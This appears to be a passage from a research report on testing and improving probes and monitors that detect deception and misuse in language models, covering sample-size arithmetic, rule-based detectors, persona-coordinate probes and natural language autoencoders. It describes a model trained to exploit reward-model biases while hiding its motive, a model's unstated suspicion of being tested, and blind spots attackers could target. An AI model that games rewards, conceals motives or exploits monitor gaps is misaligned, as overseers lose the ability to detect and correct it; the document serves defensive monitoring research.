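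Chance also affects the lowest subcase score more than it affects the average. If a monitor would catch 80% of all examples in each of 16 subcases, and the developer tests each subcase with 20 examples, the lowest of the 16 scores would average about 63%, even though no subcase is harder than the others. The developer should therefore retest the worst subcase on new examples before concluding that the monitor does worse on it.

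The test list should also be independent of the training list, so that the two don't share gaps. *Shieldstral* (2026) tested a safety classifier on 90 categories designed independently of its training categories. The negative examples came from closely related categories of harm, which suits a classifier that checks one category at a time. A monitor for harm in general should flag those examples too, so its negative examples need to be harmless.

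### How many examples does a test need?

If a monitor misses a share m of a subcase, the chance that it catches n independent examples in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A test rules out a miss rate with 95% confidence when a monitor with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of doing so well. A monitor that catches ten out of ten examples may therefore still miss up to about 26% of the subcase. As with false alarms, showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 examples with no misses, or 93 with one miss. These numbers assume independent examples. If a language model writes 59 versions of the same misleading report, they provide little more evidence than one version.

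Finding a severe gap takes far fewer examples than ruling out a small one. If a monitor catches only 10% of a subcase, it will catch at most two of five examples 99% of the time. A monitor that catches 95% would catch two or fewer in about one of every 900 such tests. A developer could therefore check 16 subcases for severe gaps with 80 examples, five for each, but would need at least 944 to show that every miss rate is below 5%.

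Similar arithmetic applies to the subcases. If a monitor passes the test on all 16 when each is left out of training in turn, up to 17% of subcases drawn in the same way could still fail. Even that figure is optimistic, because unlisted subcases are not a random draw. People may have overlooked them because they look unlike the familiar ones, and an attacker may choose them for that reason. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues likewise note that new treatments and diseases can make medical lists obsolete at any time.

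### Adding examples and narrow probes

Methods that train a classifier to do well on its worst group can help with a subcase only after someone has found it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), another paper on medical imaging, notes that these methods require groups that are known or can be approximated.

A developer who finds a missed subcase may have only a few real examples of it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes trained on one to ten positive examples of spam or dishonest answers. Using all the available negative examples, instead of an equal number of each class, raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by about 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. For spam, adding positive examples written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding enough generated examples to increase the number of positives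 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated text.

The developer can add the new examples to the existing probe's training data or train a separate probe. Separate probes avoid forcing a single direction to cover everything, and Natarajan and colleagues found that probes matched to a type of deception usually beat a general one. However, the false alarms add up. If 20 probes each flag 1% of harmless texts independently, the share of harmless texts that at least one of them flags is

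1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

To bring the total false-positive rate back to 1%, the probes have to split that 1% among them, like the ten detectors in the toy model, so each can flag only about 0.05% of harmless texts. If scores are normally distributed, a probe whose subcase averages 4 standard deviations above harmless text would then catch 76% of that subcase instead of 95%. Confirming such a low false-positive rate with 95% confidence would also require testing the probe on about 6,000 harmless texts without a false alarm.

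Real probes overlap, so the total for 20 of them should be below 18%. But probes as similar as the 55 that Shah and colleagues trained also add little coverage.

Each probe also needs careful training data. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each of their four concepts, and people labelled at least 360 per concept to check the automatic labels. At that rate, 20 concepts would take about 230,000 generated examples and at least 7,200 human labels. The texts can be reused for any model, and once the team had compressed the activations, probes with fewer than 80 weights had good accuracy.

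### Rules built from smaller detectors

A developer can train detectors for simpler components and combine them, instead of training a detector for every subcase. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) uses 23 components, called cognitive elements, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing tax. It then defines each kind of misuse with logical rules. The rule for a tax scam requires both making a threat and discussing tax. The rule for phishing requires creating content and at least one of three other elements, such as telling someone to click a link.

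To collect training data for an element, the team gives the model short example texts and asks it to revise them while thinking about that element. A small neural network learns to recognise all 23 elements from the resulting activations. During a conversation, the network records which elements have appeared so far, and an alarm goes off when they satisfy a rule. Monitoring adds less than 1% to the time the model takes per token.

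On Mistral 7B, the rules had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for each of nine kinds of misuse. They flagged almost none of the harmless conversations about the same topics, such as questions about ethnic cultures in the test for racist content. A classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse had an average AUROC of 0.97, but it flagged 7% of these harmless conversations on average and 35% in the phishing test.

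The advantage did not extend to ordinary text. Rozenfeld and colleagues report false alarms on 0.8% of everyday dialogues from the DialogSum dataset but 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, where the direct classifier flagged 3%. Nine independent rules, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would together produce about as many false alarms as on UltraChat. The training method may also contribute, because it uses no harmless text. In a similar case, Karne trained a text monitor on requests in several wordings. Without ordinary messages among the harmless examples, its threshold had to be raised so far that recall fell to 40%.

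Rules make some new subcases easy to cover. If scammers start promising tax refunds instead of making threats, the existing rule will miss them because it requires both taxation and a threat. In the version with continuous scores, a rule's score is the geometric mean of its elements' probabilities, so taxation at 0.95 and a threat at 0.01 give only 0.10. An operator who learns of the new scam can add "builds trust" as an alternative to "threatens" without retraining anything.

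In principle, a tool could also write the rules. The team's tool generated elements and rules from descriptions of outside datasets, and these rules caught 76% of requests for phishing guidance and 91% to 98% of the cases in three other tests. The paper gives no false-positive rates for these tests. Somebody had to describe each kind of misuse first, so the tests do not show that rules catch kinds nobody has described. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the conversations in the main test, which may have made that test easier.

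### Training probes in persona coordinates

The remedies so far add detectors. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, instead try to stop a probe from using features that will not transfer. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. Each persona answered the same ten questions about what to disclose, for example when handing over a project with embarrassing problems.

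Averaging the activations for each persona gives one vector per persona. The team subtracts the average of all these vectors and finds the directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ along which the personas differ most. A probe then receives only three numbers for an activation z:

(z·u₁, z·u₂, z·u₃)

In terms of the earlier toy model, this helps if the three directions contain most of what the subcases share and little of what is specific to one dataset. It also discards specific directions that a probe could use to recognise familiar cases.

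Mahadik and Skapars trained and tested probes on pairs drawn from five deception datasets. The persona directions improved transfer for most pairs, especially where an ordinary probe did badly, but some scores fell when the training and test data came from the same dataset. The gains were similar on five sycophancy datasets, which formed two groups. Ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, and the persona directions improved transfer between the groups.

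The method also needs only 320 answers to produce the deception directions, with a default assistant persona and two versions of each instruction. The questions are all about omissions, but several of the test datasets consist of outright lies, so the gains suggest that some of what separates honest from deceptive personas applies to both omissions and lies.

The evidence is still limited. The team tested two small Llama models, and the smallest test set had 22 examples, 11 from each class. At that size, a useless probe's AUROC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.13 by chance. The team also measured only AUROC, which doesn't show how many more cases a monitor would catch at a 1% false-positive rate. In addition, the personas were instructed to deceive, and Luikham found that probes trained on instructed deception transferred less well to spontaneous deception than probes trained on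 spontaneous deception did to instructed deception.

### Describing activations in words

All of these methods need someone to choose the concepts in advance. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built at Anthropic do not. One copy of the language model receives a single activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. A second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate:

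loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, V generates its description, and R turns that description back into numbers. The trained versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The most relevant test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its training data included a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide why. AI agents that could read the autoencoder's descriptions worked out the motive without access to the model's training data, even though the autoencoder's training text did not mention the study.

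Sparse autoencoders trained on similar general text did not reliably help. Their latents revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the general concept that connected them. The natural language autoencoder also missed the general concept when the team trained it on a later layer, although its output still mentioned specific biases, so what it misses depends on which layer it reads. It also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have contained information about the study from the beginning.

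The descriptions contained many false details, and further training did not make them more accurate. For a text on Korean historical records, one description included a source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and a grading model flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This revealed suspicions that the model had not written down. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing tests. With so few transcripts, the true rate of flags on ordinary coding transcripts could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. In one evaluation, the method found less suspicion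 than the model had expressed openly, apparently because the random tokens missed the relevant passage.

Each description takes about 500 tokens, so 50 of them take 25,000. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens, which makes the method unsuitable for continuous monitoring. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

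### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Known subcases | Unlisted subcases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many narrow probes | Strong, with good examples of each | Weak, since each probe fits its own subcase | Add up unless thresholds rise |
| Rules over small detectors (Rozenfeld and colleagues) | AUROC of at least 0.98 on nine kinds of misuse | Covered only if the required elements are present | Almost none on related topics, 8.8% on UltraChat |
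| Persona coordinates (Mahadik and Skapars) | Sometimes worse than an ordinary probe | Better transfer between most pairs of datasets | Unknown at a fixed threshold |
| Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Too slow to check all text | Can reveal concepts that nobody listed | 4% of coding transcripts, for one concept |

Redesigned dictionaries are missing from the table because the evidence that they close gaps comes mainly from spelling.

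Narrow probes or rules are the best choice for known subcases, as long as the developer measures false alarms for the whole set on ordinary traffic. Persona coordinates are also worth testing because they add little overhead, but the evidence is too weak to rely on them for unlisted subcases.

Natural language autoencoders are more useful for searching than for monitoring. A developer could run probes, which take little compute, on every conversation, then use an autoencoder to describe a random sample of those the probes did not flag and look for signs of deception in the descriptions. If the search turned up a new subcase, the developer could collect examples and train a probe for it. Suppose that one in 1,000 unflagged conversations contains the new subcase and that the descriptions always reveal it. The developer would need to sample about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including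 at least one that contains it. If the descriptions for each conversation took 25,000 tokens, they would total about 75 million tokens. A rarer subcase would require a proportionally larger sample.
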